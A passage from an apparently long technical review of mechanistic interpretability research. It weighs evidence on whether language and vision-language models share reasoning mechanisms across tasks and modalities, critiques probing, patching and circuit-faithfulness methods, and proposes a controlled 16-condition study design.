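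The word "local" may be misleading here, because Gröger and colleagues used the original 1,024 pictures, so ten neighbours were about 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues point out that the same coarse agreement persists in their own experiments, while agreement on much closer neighbours falls sharply.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues raised a different objection, that the earlier comparison had changed two things at once. The local measure depended only on which items were related, while the global one also depended on how strongly. To separate the two, they joined all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that the two models' trees shared. After calibration, this overlap also rose with model ability, and its correlation with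 the nearest-neighbour score across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

They then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight according to how well the two models agreed on its length:

w = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

D_A and D_B are the rescaled distances in the two models, and here τ sets how strict the comparison is. For distances that differ by 10%, w is 0.91 when τ is 1, but 0.39 when τ is 0.1. At τ = 0.1, the neighbour score kept 39% of its original value and the tree score 35%. The trend with model ability also flattened, which is more informative than the lower scores because a stricter test has to lower them. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

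The evidence for global agreement is weaker than the close match between the two scores suggests. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree, so some of the match follows from how the tree is constructed. This study also used the 1,024 pictures, so the objection that the agreement is coarse still applies.

Huh and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to these studies. In an earlier Quanta Magazine article, *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), their senior author, Phillip Isola, defended the search for common features by arguing that they explain more than differences do. Alexei Efros, who later co-wrote the study with Koepke, objected that the Wikipedia pictures and captions had been chosen to contain similar information.

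### Similar representations, different computations

Two models could agree perfectly on which inputs are neighbours and still reason differently. For example, both could arrange the numbers from 0 to 99 in exactly the same way, while one finds sums in a stored table and the other adds angles on circles.

Two models could also run the same algorithm and still get a low nearest-neighbour score. Suppose one model stores numbers in decimal and another in binary, and both add the rightmost digits first and carry. Different numbers are similar in each model. In binary, 37 and 5 differ in only one place (100101 and 000101), but in decimal, 37 and 05 differ in both. The networks trained on shuffles are a real example, if Chughtai and colleagues are right that they run one algorithm on different sets of matrices.

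The platonic experiments are even further from reasoning, because they compare how models represent pictures and captions, not how they solve problems. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) makes the related philosophical argument that alignment between models cannot establish what an internal state represents, and that researchers also need to find out what the rest of the system does with it.

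### What would count as a shared reasoning mechanism?

Researchers can't match the neurons of unrelated models by position. Even within one model, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that different subsets of neurons often reproduced the same behaviour, especially when the model's confidence in its answer was low. Requiring a list of matching components to show that two models share a mechanism is therefore unrealistic and unnecessary.

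Researchers could instead compare the steps that each model takes. For deduction, they might hypothesize that a model looks up a rule, stores the rule's conclusion and uses it to find the next rule. They would look for these intermediate results in every model, whichever heads or neurons carry them, and change them one at a time. If the models share the mechanism, replacing the stored conclusion B with D should make all of them continue with a rule that starts with D. Changing the selected rule should change the stored conclusion but not the given facts.

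A more demanding test would transfer an intermediate result from one model to another. Researchers would first use ordinary text to learn a translation between the two models' activations. They would then take the activation for D from the first model, translate it and insert it into the second while it works on a different problem. If the second model continued correctly from D, that would show it can use the first model's intermediate result. The translation should be simple, such as a rotation, because a complex one could learn to do the reasoning itself.

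A successful transfer would show that both models use compatible intermediate results, but they could still compute those results differently. The test also needs models known to solve the problem in another way. In arithmetic, for example, Lin and colleagues trained one GPT-2 model that worked through the steps in order and another that combined the numbers directly. A test that can't distinguish those two mechanisms would be too lenient. The models that pass should also come from different developers, share no base model, and not have learned from one another's outputs. Otherwise, they could have inherited the mechanism instead of arriving at it separately.

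## Do different interpretability techniques give the same answer?

Hoveyda and colleagues want to find patterns that hold across interpretability techniques as well as across reasoning types and modalities. If a pattern appears with only one technique, it may be an artifact of that technique. But techniques test for different kinds of sharing, so two of them can give different results for the same model without either being wrong.

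| Technique | Sharing it can detect | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | One classifier reads the same information in both tasks | The model may not use the information, or the probe may respond to the format of the prompts |
| Logit lens | The same intermediate word, such as "Texas", appears in both tasks | It misses information that does not yet resemble a word |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | The same feature is active in both tasks | The feature may respond to wording, and the SAE may miss anything spread over many directions |
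| Patching | The same components carry the difference between two prompts, or a vector from one task works in the other | It misses components that respond identically to both prompts |
| Ablation | Both tasks fail without the same components | The model may need those components for any text, and backups can hide others that matter |

Different techniques gave conflicting results for the backtracking vectors from base models, which looked irrelevant through the logit lens but still made reasoning models backtrack. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) found another conflict in transformers that search for formulas to fit data. Direct logit attribution, which measures how much each component adds directly to the answer's score, consistently produced larger circuits than patching. Larger circuits overlap more, so direct logit attribution would probably also make two tasks look more alike.

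### A probe that identified the dataset

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* tested whether probes can distinguish types of reasoning in Qwen3-14B. The researchers took 250 questions from each of three datasets: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction. (This ARC consists of school science questions, not the abstract puzzles of the same name.) At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the type of reasoning from the activation at the prompt's last token.

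At layer 32 of 40, the probe identified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy. But every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI, so the probe could have succeeded by recognising the dataset. The datasets differ in topic, vocabulary and layout, and αNLI offers two possible answers where the others offer four. The number of answers can't fully explain the result, because a probe still separated the two four-answer datasets almost perfectly.

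The researchers then tried to remove the effect of format. They used regression to predict each activation from the dataset, the number of possible answers and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained the probe on what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that the separation comes entirely from format.

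However, this result was almost guaranteed. Removing the part of the activations that the dataset predicts amounts to subtracting each dataset's average. Suppose the three datasets average 6, 2 and −1 along some direction. After the subtraction, all three average 0, and a linear probe has almost nothing left to use, whether the original differences came from layout or from reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that they may have removed real information about reasoning, and leave a milder correction to future work. Their experiment shows that the original 100% is not evidence of separate mechanisms, but it can't show that the model represents all three types alike.

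### Does the model use one strategy?

The researchers also argue that the model reasons in a largely uniform way. They wrote a description of each type of reasoning and matched each written trace to the description whose activations were most similar. The match agreed with the dataset's label 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance.

The paper treats this agreement as barely above chance. But if all 750 traces were scored, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so agreement is more than five standard errors above chance. By the criterion in the paper's methods section, agreement significantly above chance would indicate that the model adapts its strategy. That conclusion is also uncertain, since a trace from αNLI might match the description of abduction simply because both mention hypotheses. And without a check that the matching recognises clear examples of each type, low agreement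 could come from a poor measure.

In a steering experiment, the researchers took the difference between two reasoning types' average activations and added it to the model's activations while it retried questions it had got wrong. The model answered 40.0% correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% with random vectors. This gap was not significant (p = 0.286) and amounts to about one question, since they used at most 15.

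A failed probe is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because the information could be at another token or in a form that a linear probe can't read. A successful probe would not show that the mechanisms differ, because a model could recognise a question as deductive and then answer it with the same heads it uses for arithmetic. As *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out, reading a concept from a model's activations does not by itself give a circuit-level explanation.

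### Information that is readable but unused

Zhang and colleagues found a mismatch between what a probe can read from BAGEL and what the model uses. BAGEL both interprets and generates images, with a separate path for each job, and each path has its own direction that separates text from images. A probe that used only the interpretation path's direction reached 73% accuracy, well above probes that used random directions, but removing this direction did not harm spatial tasks more than symbolic ones. Removing the generation path's direction harmed spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than symbolic ones.

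They propose three diagnostics to explain such mismatches. *Concentration* measures how much of an activation h lies along a direction a of length 1:

c = average of (h · a)² / ‖h‖²

If h is (3, 4) and a is (1, 0), c is 9/25, or 36%. The size of c doesn't reliably show how important a direction is. In BAGEL's generation path, c was 47–58%, mostly because all the activations had a similar large component along the direction. After the researchers subtracted the average activation, c fell to 0.4–3.2%. In layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, c was just 0.14% after the same subtraction, but removing the direction there sharply lowered navigation scores.

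*Alignment* compares the direction that makes a property readable with the direction the model uses:

A = |cos(a_readable, a_causal)|

When the alignment A is near 0, a probe can succeed on a direction that has little effect on the answer. The definition is sensible, but calculating A requires already knowing the causal direction. Zhang and colleagues instead compared the text–image direction with the direction of greatest variation. The cosine was above 0.85 in the interpretation path, where removing the text–image direction had no selective effect, and about 0.42 in the generation path, where removing it did. These cosines suggest how entangled the text–image direction is with the model's dominant activity, but they don't measure A.

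*Semantic location* refers to which contrast between prompts reveals the direction that matters. In Chameleon-30B, a text–image direction had no selective effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths, but a direction that separated navigation prompts from boolean expressions had an effect of 6.3 points on new questions (confidence interval 0.1 to 12.4). A text–image direction built from real pictures also had a strong effect, so the original null result came from testing the wrong direction.

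The diagnostics can explain a mismatch but can't replace an intervention. Alignment and semantic location both depend on interventions, and concentration can be high or low whether or not the model uses a direction.

### Neurons that are necessary but uninformative

Different interventions on the same neurons can also give different results. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* examined 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B as the model answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting the neurons to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for both rephrased and new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question.

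The model depends on these neurons, but they seem to contain no information about which city is right. Zeroing such neurons could harm performance on arithmetic, deduction and questions about pictures, which would make a constant background signal look like a shared reasoning mechanism. This may help explain why removing the neurons that Cui and colleagues found in both a language model and a VLM reduced every test score to zero.

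Patching has a related weakness, because it can change a model's answer partly by disrupting the model. In another experiment, three small models answered questions that combine two facts, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the film's main character made the models prefer "Simba", the intermediate answer. A similar shift occurred in 28 of 32 questions. But activations from unrelated questions also removed most of the preference for the right answer, so part of the effect was disruption. The shift towards "Simba" is therefore more informative than the loss of "Scar".

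### Which techniques find the right components?

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares techniques on the same tasks and models. One part scores methods for finding circuits. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and estimates

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

where f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the edges. A score of 0 is best. The table shows some of the results.

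| Method | Mary and John task, GPT-2 small | Mary and John task, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
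| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.76 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall. Activation patching did surprisingly badly in Qwen, perhaps because the researchers ran this slow method on fewer examples. It also tests one edge at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. Information flow routes, which compares vectors without intervening on the model, was sometimes no better than choosing edges at random.

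The other part of the benchmark tests whether techniques can find a particular variable inside a model. For addition, the hypothesis is that the model stores whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the stored value for 17 + 25 with the one from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best technique overall learns directions from examples of how the output should change. SAE features were no better than the individual entries of the activation vector. For the carry, no technique produced the predicted answer more than 65% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. The techniques may have failed to find the variable, or the model may not carry at all, which would fit the evidence that it adds using circles and heuristics.

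Two methods can both score well on the benchmark and still find different circuits. Li and Subramani compared two attribution methods, integrated gradients and relevance patching, and found a correlation of only 0.36 between the scores the methods gave to components. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the specificity gap (the extra damage from ablating a task's own circuit) was 0.7 points with integrated gradients but 5.4 points with relevance patching.

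The components that a method favours may explain part of this. With integrated gradients, MLP blocks made up at least 93% of each circuit in the two Gemma 2 models. These models have only 26 such blocks, and a circuit of the size Li and Subramani used would contain about 21 of them. Any two circuits must therefore share at least 16, which would make even unrelated tasks look alike.

Combining methods may give more reliable circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a competition based on the benchmark, entries did particularly well when they combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable effects.

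### Faithfulness depends on the test

The benchmark uses one method to disable the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* showed that other reasonable methods can give quite different scores. They can even reverse the ranking of circuit-finding techniques, so the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports several checks instead of one number.

Results also depend on which connections count as part of the circuit. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, not just the connections that the search selected. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

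The usual formula is also unstable on ordinary questions, as Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, showed with multiple-choice questions about marketing. On one question, the model's preference for the right answer was 0.96 on the clean prompt and 0.53 on the contrasting one. With only the circuit intact, it was −0.13, which gives a faithfulness of about −1.5. Another circuit scored 2.15. Wu and Barez propose a score that stays between 0 and 1:

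NDF = 1 − min(|(b − m) / (b − b′)|, 1)

As before, m is the circuit's result, and b and b′ are the whole model's results on the clean and contrasting prompts. Both circuits score 0 on this measure, which is more stable but doesn't distinguish a circuit that favours the right answer too strongly from one that favours a wrong answer.

### Many circuits for one task

A model may have more than one perfectly faithful circuit for the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes a search that penalises overlap with a circuit it has already found. In GPT-2, the search found two circuits for the Mary and John task that were both 100% accurate. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96, an IoU of 4.1%. Across 20 searches, the circuits used 7,382 different edges, only 11 of which appeared in every circuit.

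The paper also proves that several such circuits must exist if, roughly, each edge adds a fixed amount to the answer's score and the right answer outscores the others by a clear margin. For example, two edges that add 5 and 3 have the same total effect as three others that add 4, 2 and 2. With tens of thousands of edges, many different sets reach nearly the same total.

But the few edges that circuits share can matter a lot, which a simple count of shared edges would miss. When the researchers removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though more than 90% of the second circuit's edges remained. They found three edges that were 87% accurate on their own. Removing any one of these from the full model changed almost nothing, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. Without all three, the search could no longer find an accurate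 circuit for the whole task, though it could for each of the task's two word orders separately.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether such differences reflect different mechanisms by having five Pythia models continue a repeated sequence of tokens. Circuits extracted from prompts with common tokens looked different from those extracted from prompts with rare tokens, but both sets worked on both kinds of prompt. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers known to use different components for two rules, which makes the failure to find one in the Pythia models more convincing.

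*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), however, found that the choice of settings can change the explanation. It searched for Mary and John circuits in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their edges. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short description of how the model does the task. The most common description placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late ones. Even among circuits of equal size, the descriptions gave different layers for 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits.

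Mahale also argues that the circuits are not interchangeable, because they tended to succeed on different examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. But about a third of the circuits had only ten edges, and circuits of the least accurate sizes were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing between the two names, so they would naturally disagree. Circuits of the most accurate sizes were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of examples. Their kappa was low because chance alone would give about 90% agreement. The low kappa is therefore weak evidence against the view that faithful circuits share a mechanism.

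A harder problem arises when several algorithms fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute this as "either but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The trained network contained 85 circuits that did the task perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. They also tested two candidate algorithms by changing the intermediate results, and both passed perfectly.

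Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer valid explanations, but larger networks had more, so it is unclear how many a foundation model would have. If one algorithm fits a model's behaviour on both text and pictures, researchers still need to show that other algorithms do not fit equally well.

### What to believe when techniques conflict

A reasonable rule is to give the most weight to the result that would be least likely if the rival explanation were true. In the probe study, both the perfect score and the chance score after the correction were likely whether or not the model distinguished types of reasoning, so neither is strong evidence. By contrast, inserting the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made Llama answer "February", which would be very unlikely if the two tasks used unrelated representations.

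By this rule, an intervention that produces a specific, predicted answer is better evidence than one that only harms performance. Harm to performance is better evidence than a successful probe or an active feature, provided that removing equally important components elsewhere does less harm. If zeroing some neurons harms performance on two tasks but exchanging their activations between prompts changes nothing, the neurons probably support the model's general operation. If a probe separates two tasks but a vector from one produces the predicted answer in the other, the model probably encodes the difference between the tasks but still uses a common representation for both.

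Cross-task tests should also carry more weight than counts of shared components. Two circuits for a single task can overlap by as little as 4%, so a low count is weak evidence that two tasks use different mechanisms. The replacement test that Nikankin and colleagues used on text and image circuits is more informative because random components could not have passed it.

A negative result should count only if the same test has detected a known case under similar conditions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* meets this standard, but the steering experiment in the probe study and the early tests of Chameleon-30B do not. The Chameleon-30B tests missed an effect that a better direction later revealed.

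## What would a study across reasoning types and modalities need to measure?

To find out whether a mechanism is shared across reasoning types and modalities, researchers would have to run the same tests on many matched tasks in one model. Hoveyda and colleagues proposed such a comparison in 2025, but nobody seems to have published a complete one. Most of what it would require already exists, including paired text and image problems, methods for comparing circuits, and experiments that train a model on one type of reasoning and test it on another.

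### Sixteen versions of a task

A workable design crosses four reasoning types (arithmetic, deduction, combining facts and spatial reasoning) with two modalities (text and images) and two surface formats (compact notation and an everyday scene), giving 16 combinations. The table shows how one deductive problem and one spatial problem could look in each of the four combinations of modality and format.

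| Modality and format | Deduction | Spatial reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Text, notation | 1 → 4, 4 → 7, 2 → 5, 5 → 8. On: 1. | Top: 3 5 8. Bottom: 1 6 9. Coin: 3. |
| Text, everyday | If lamp 1 is on, lamp 4 comes on. If lamp 4 is on, lamp 7 comes on. If lamp 2 is on, lamp 5 comes on. If lamp 5 is on, lamp 8 comes on. Lamp 1 is on. | Tiles 3, 5 and 8 form a row from left to right. Directly below them, in the same order, are tiles 1, 6 and 9. A coin lies on tile 3. |
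| Image, notation | A diagram of six numbers joined by four arrows, with the 1 highlighted | A plain grid of six numbers, with a small disc beside the 3 |
| Image, everyday | A drawing of six numbered lamps joined by four one-way cables, with lamp 1 lit | A photograph of six numbered tiles, with a coin on tile 3 |
| Question in all four cells | Which number comes on last? | The coin moves one place right, then one place down. Which number is it on? |
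| Answer | 7 | 6 |

Both problems take two steps, and each contrasting prompt changes only the starting point. The answer is 8 if lamp 2 is on instead, and 9 if the coin starts on tile 5.

The other two types of reasoning, arithmetic and combining facts, can be tested in the same way. The arithmetic prompts could use "2 + 5", a story about apples, two groups of dots with a plus sign, and a photograph of two piles of apples. For combining facts, the model could see or read about a web and be asked how many legs its maker has. The answer is 8, or 6 if the contrasting prompt shows a honeycomb. Every answer in the study is then a single digit. Each prompt could also list the digits from 1 to 9, so that the model can always copy the answer from the prompt.

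The 16 cells form 120 pairs. In 24 of them only the reasoning type differs, in 8 only the modality, and in 8 only the format. By comparing these pairs, researchers could estimate the effect of each factor separately, which they can't do when the arithmetic questions come from one benchmark and the deductive ones from another.

Changing the form of a problem can also change the reasoning it requires. If a text states that 3 is left of 6 and 6 is left of 9, the model has to infer that 3 is left of 9, but a picture shows this directly. The spatial problem therefore gives the full layout in every cell and asks about a movement. Coordinates would be a poor notation for the layout because the model could solve the problem by adding them. The deductive problem also has a weakness, because a model could trace the arrows in the diagram as lines without treating them as rules.

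### Problems that exist in both text and images

Several benchmarks already pair text and images. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) draws its questions from chess, chemistry, music and graph theory, which each have a standard text notation and a standard visual one. For example, a model receives a chess position either as a string of characters or as a picture of the board. *SEAM* uses these notations because a screenshot of a written question mainly tests whether a model can recognise symbols. Its 3,200 questions would be a good source, but they are sorted by subject rather than reasoning type, and some text versions are hard because models split the notation into awkward tokens.

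Another benchmark, IsoBench, pairs items such as a mathematical function and its graph, and also gives some functions as computer code. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) avoids the code version because, with it, a model that handles code better than prose would appear to handle text better than images. *XModBench* (2025) extends the pairing to audio.

*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) looks like a first step toward the original proposal and shares two of its five authors. It tested 15 models on the same questions presented as text, as an image of the text, and as a mixture, counting only questions that the model could transcribe perfectly. The share of questions with the same answer in all three forms ranged from 6.6% to 90.7% across models. Models with more similar activations for matching text and images also tended to be more consistent. But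 the experiment compared answers and activations, not circuits, so it doesn't show where in the model the processing of text and images diverges.

### Controls

| Control | Example | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same input without reasoning | "Which number is on at the start?" | The circuits share only the components that read the problem |
| Same answer format without reasoning | "The number is 7. Which number is it?" | The circuits share only the components that write a digit |
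| Matched difficulty | Add steps or irrelevant lamps until accuracy is similar in every cell | The circuits differ because one task is harder |
| Matched wording | Use the same question after the text and the image | The circuits respond to vocabulary |
| Blank image | Add a white picture to the text problem | The circuits differ because only one prompt contains an image |
| Weak model | Repeat the analysis in a model that can only guess | The method produces the pattern without any reasoning |

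A study should control for answer format because format alone can produce a large overlap. When Li and Subramani used relevance patching, a colour-copying task and two sets of science questions had overlaps of 0.46 to 0.86, apparently because all three were multiple-choice. With integrated gradients, tasks as different as Boolean logic and the Mary and John task could have identical circuits of heads and MLP blocks in the Gemma 2 models.

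Researchers would have to match difficulty for each combination of reasoning type and modality, not just on average, because images don't make every task harder by the same amount. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which shows questions as pictures of text, Ovis2.5-9B lost 1.0 point on perception questions but 9.4 on reasoning questions. Choosing a recent model would make this matching easier. *VisTIRA* (2026) reports a gap between text and images of 5.4 points on a set of mathematics problems for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only 1 to 2 points for two smaller Qwen3-VL models.

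Models may also reason less when they see an image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models wrote much shorter solutions to problems shown as pictures and often skipped intermediate steps. If the study let the model write out its steps, the text and image conditions could differ in how much it wrote. Requiring an immediate one-digit answer would avoid this, but it may widen the accuracy gap again, so the researchers would need a pilot to find problems the model can solve without writing.

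The blank image gives both prompts the same number of image tokens. It probably wouldn't make the problems harder, since accuracy changed by at most one point when *TokenSwap* (2026) added white images to text questions.

An early training checkpoint of the model under study could serve as the weak model, and would be a closer match than GPT-2 small, which Han and colleagues used. Researchers could compare only the overlaps in such a checkpoint, because faithfulness scores are unstable when a model gives the right answer only slightly more probability than the alternatives.

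### The order of measurement

**1. A faithful circuit for each cell.** The circuits should include attention heads and MLP neurons and reproduce at least 80% of the model's performance. The researchers should extract each circuit twice, once from each half of the prompts, to estimate the maximum overlap.

**2. Overlap against the controls.** Random circuits are too weak a comparison, so researchers could place each overlap on a scale between the no-reasoning control and the maximum:

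adjusted overlap = (O_AB − O_control) / (O_max − O_control)

O_AB is the overlap between the circuits for cells A and B. O_control is the average overlap between each cell's circuit and the other cell's no-reasoning control. O_max is the overlap between two circuits from the same cell. If these are 0.32, 0.25 and 0.60, the adjusted overlap is (0.32 − 0.25) / (0.60 − 0.25), or 0.2. Most of the raw overlap of 0.32 also appears in the comparisons with no-reasoning controls, so that part isn't evidence of shared reasoning mechanisms.

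**3. Cross-cell faithfulness and ablation.** Overlap can still mislead in both directions. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* compared two variants of an entity-binding task in Qwen2.5-7B whose circuits had an overlap of 0.46, which is normal for variants of one task. One variant's circuit recovered only 39% of the model's performance on the other variant, whose own circuit recovered 93%. By contrast, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found circuits for subject–verb agreement that differed in structure but transferred almost fully to one another's prompts.

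Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts between text and image circuits. At each stage of the circuit, researchers should also swap in the matching part from a different reasoning type and from a no-reasoning control. If those swaps work as well as the ones between text and image, the part isn't specific to the task.

The numbered lamps and tiles allow a more precise test. When lamp 1 is on, the intermediate result is lamp 4. If researchers replaced the model's representation of lamp 4 with one for lamp 5, the answer should change from 7 to 8. They could also use the representation of 5 from the spatial problem, where it is the first tile the coin crosses. If the model then answered 8, its deduction would be using a result from its spatial reasoning. This would be good evidence that both kinds of reasoning represent results in a common format, but not that the model uses the same steps to move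 coins and apply rules. Researchers could check whether any 5 has the same effect by using one from a control problem that requires no reasoning.

Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, used a control that would suit this test. They studied cyclic tasks in Qwen2.5-7B, such as counting through the weekdays or the months. While the model did one task, they disabled the neurons in another task's circuit, then gave those neurons the activations they had during that other task. Activations from the same shift, such as two steps forward in both tasks, restored more of the lost preference for the right answer than activations from a different shift did, even though the tasks' circuits had a median overlap of only 0.12. The difference was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is full recovery.

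This control is stricter than using random activations because it changes only the operation and keeps the source task and neurons the same. But the matched problems also ended at roughly the same point in their cycles, so the activations may have carried the result rather than the operation. The study was small, and all its tasks required the same kind of calculation.

5. The first four measurements all depend on the choice of contrasting prompts, so the study also needs **one independent technique**. Attribution graphs, which *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapted to VLMs, would provide a useful check. Researchers could also amplify and remove sparse autoencoder features, as in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026). In that study, amplifying a selected set of features improved reasoning, but amplifying all the features relevant to a task caused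 interference. Researchers would therefore have to choose the features before looking at the results for the other cells.

### Problems the model solves and problems it fails

The original proposal also covers how circuits differ between success and failure. Comparing all the solved problems with all the failed ones would mostly compare easy problems with hard ones, so it would be better to use problems that the model solves in one cell and fails in another. There should be plenty of these, since even GPT-5-mini, the most consistent of the 21 models that Tang and colleagues tested in 2025, gave the same answer to the text and image versions of only 63% of questions.

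For each failure, researchers could first check whether the model can correctly answer a question about the same picture that requires no reasoning. If it can't, it has misread the picture. If it can, they could check whether a probe finds the correct intermediate result, and then whether inserting that result from the version the model solved corrects the answer. If it does, the failure would lie at or before that step. If the model still fails, the problem would more likely lie in a later step.

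*Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) ran a simpler version of this comparison on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. It gave models each problem as text, as an image, and as text extracted from the image. Models did worse on the images even though they could read them well, which the study attributes to difficulty in reasoning from visual representations. Shorter written solutions could also explain some of the gap, which is another reason to study one-digit answers first.

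### Does training on one type help another?

A study can change a model's mechanisms through training instead of only observing them. If deduction and spatial reasoning share a mechanism, training the model on deduction should also affect its spatial reasoning. Published results disagree on whether it does.

| Study | Effects across domains |
|---|---|
| *REASONING GYM* (2025) | Training on logic improved pattern recognition by 13.3 points and graph problems by 9.1. Training on games improved algebra by 21.8. |
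| *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) | Mathematics, code and science gained from training in other domains. Logic, simulation and tables gained little. |
| *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) | Training on puzzles helped with mathematics but not with code. |
| *When Domains Interact* (2026) | Logic and puzzles gained little from other domains. Training on mathematics after science lowered science accuracy by 12.9 points. |

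Even the positive results are hard to interpret. The model that improved at algebra after training on games was still poor at the games, so it probably learned something more general, such as how to format an answer or how long to keep working. Both studies that found weak transfer to logic suggest an ordinary explanation, which is that models see little logic before reinforcement learning and therefore need direct practice.

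Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, avoided this uncertainty by training a model with 107 million parameters entirely on stories they generated. They compared 15 ways of distributing the difficulty of the training problems. The distributions that improved deduction most also tended to improve abduction, and the same was true of induction and analogy. However, the deductive and abductive problems were about events, while the other two types were about family relationships. Every training mixture also contained all four types, so the experiment can't show whether training on one type helps another.

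When two tasks share a mechanism, training on one can also hurt performance on the other. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, trained small models on one language task, such as translation, and tested them on another, such as judging sentiment. Performance on the second task tended to fall further when the two tasks had more of their important components in common. Freezing the shared components during training prevented part of the loss, so those components were at least partly responsible. None of these tasks tested reasoning, but the result shows that a lack of improvement on a second task is not evidence of separate mechanisms.

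The prediction that training on one type of reasoning will help another only if the two share a mechanism is therefore too simple. A better test would be to train three copies of the model on deduction: one normally, one with the components that deduction shares with spatial reasoning frozen, and one with equally important but unshared components frozen. If training affects spatial reasoning through the shared components, any gain or loss in spatial reasoning should shrink much more when those components are frozen than when the unshared ones are. Researchers should also train a copy on the no-reasoning controls to measure how much of the change comes from practice with the format.

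In *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), steering with a vector trained on mathematics also improved logic, and raised coding scores by 1.5 to 3 points in four models. *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that steering with vectors for deduction, induction or abduction improved performance, and that combining information from the different types helped further. These results need the same caution, because a vector that simply made the model more careful could produce them. The case for a shared reasoning mechanism would be more convincing if a deduction vector improved spatial reasoning but not equally difficult questions that required no reasoning.

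### What each pattern of results would mean

| Explanation | Overlap beyond the controls | Using one type's circuit for another | Exchanging the middle stage | Training on another type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared components | High across types | Works, and ablating it harms both types | Works | Clear effect, which freezing the shared components reduces |
| A shared algorithm in different components | Low | Mostly fails | Both types go through the same steps, and intermediate results from one may work in the other | Little effect |
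| Shared input and output only | Near zero | No better than a control circuit | Fails, although the first and last stages are interchangeable | No more effect than training on the controls |
| Domain modules | High between arithmetic and deduction, low between either and spatial reasoning | Works only within a domain | Works only within a domain | Mostly affects the same domain |
| Separate heuristics | Low even between two formats of one type | Often fails on new formats or numbers | Works for some problems only | Helps only with similar problems |

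A shared algorithm would be the hardest of these to establish, since exchanges could succeed just because intermediate results share a format. Researchers would also have to show that a plausible alternative algorithm would produce different answers.

A study could also find that circuits overlap little but are interchangeable. This would suggest redundant components, as in the later stages of the text and image circuits that Nikankin and colleagues compared. The answer could differ by modality. For instance, arithmetic and deduction might share components in text but not in images, where deduction could depend on tracing lines.

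The researchers should set the thresholds for "high" and "low" using cases where the answer is known, before they test the 16 cells. Two halves of the same cell should count as sharing a mechanism, while two small networks trained to solve the same problems by different methods should not.

### Cost

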